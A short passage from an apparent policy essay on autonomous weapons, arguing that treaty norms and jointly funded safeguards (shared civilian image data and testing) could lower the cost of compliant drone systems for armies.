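Norms can also change what armies buy, as they did for years after the Mine Ban Treaty, even in countries that never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons might similarly influence governments that depend on foreign arms or care about their reputation. It would also give arms companies a reason to develop compliant systems, since they could sell them to many armies and spread F over more units. It would have less influence on an army whose commanders want to hit civilian vehicles.

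Supplying safeguards for free avoids the objection because it makes careful systems cheaper instead of making crude ones more expensive. Let's Encrypt did this for websites. For drones, governments could jointly pay for labelled pictures of civilians and the thousands of trials needed to test a check, which would remove much of F for every army that joined. In September the United States proposed sharing practices, which would be a modest start. Pooling data would have to be voluntary, since Turkey said on record that nothing in the experts' text should require anyone to share source code or training data. Armies might also hesitate to share a working check, because an enemy could study how to fool it.
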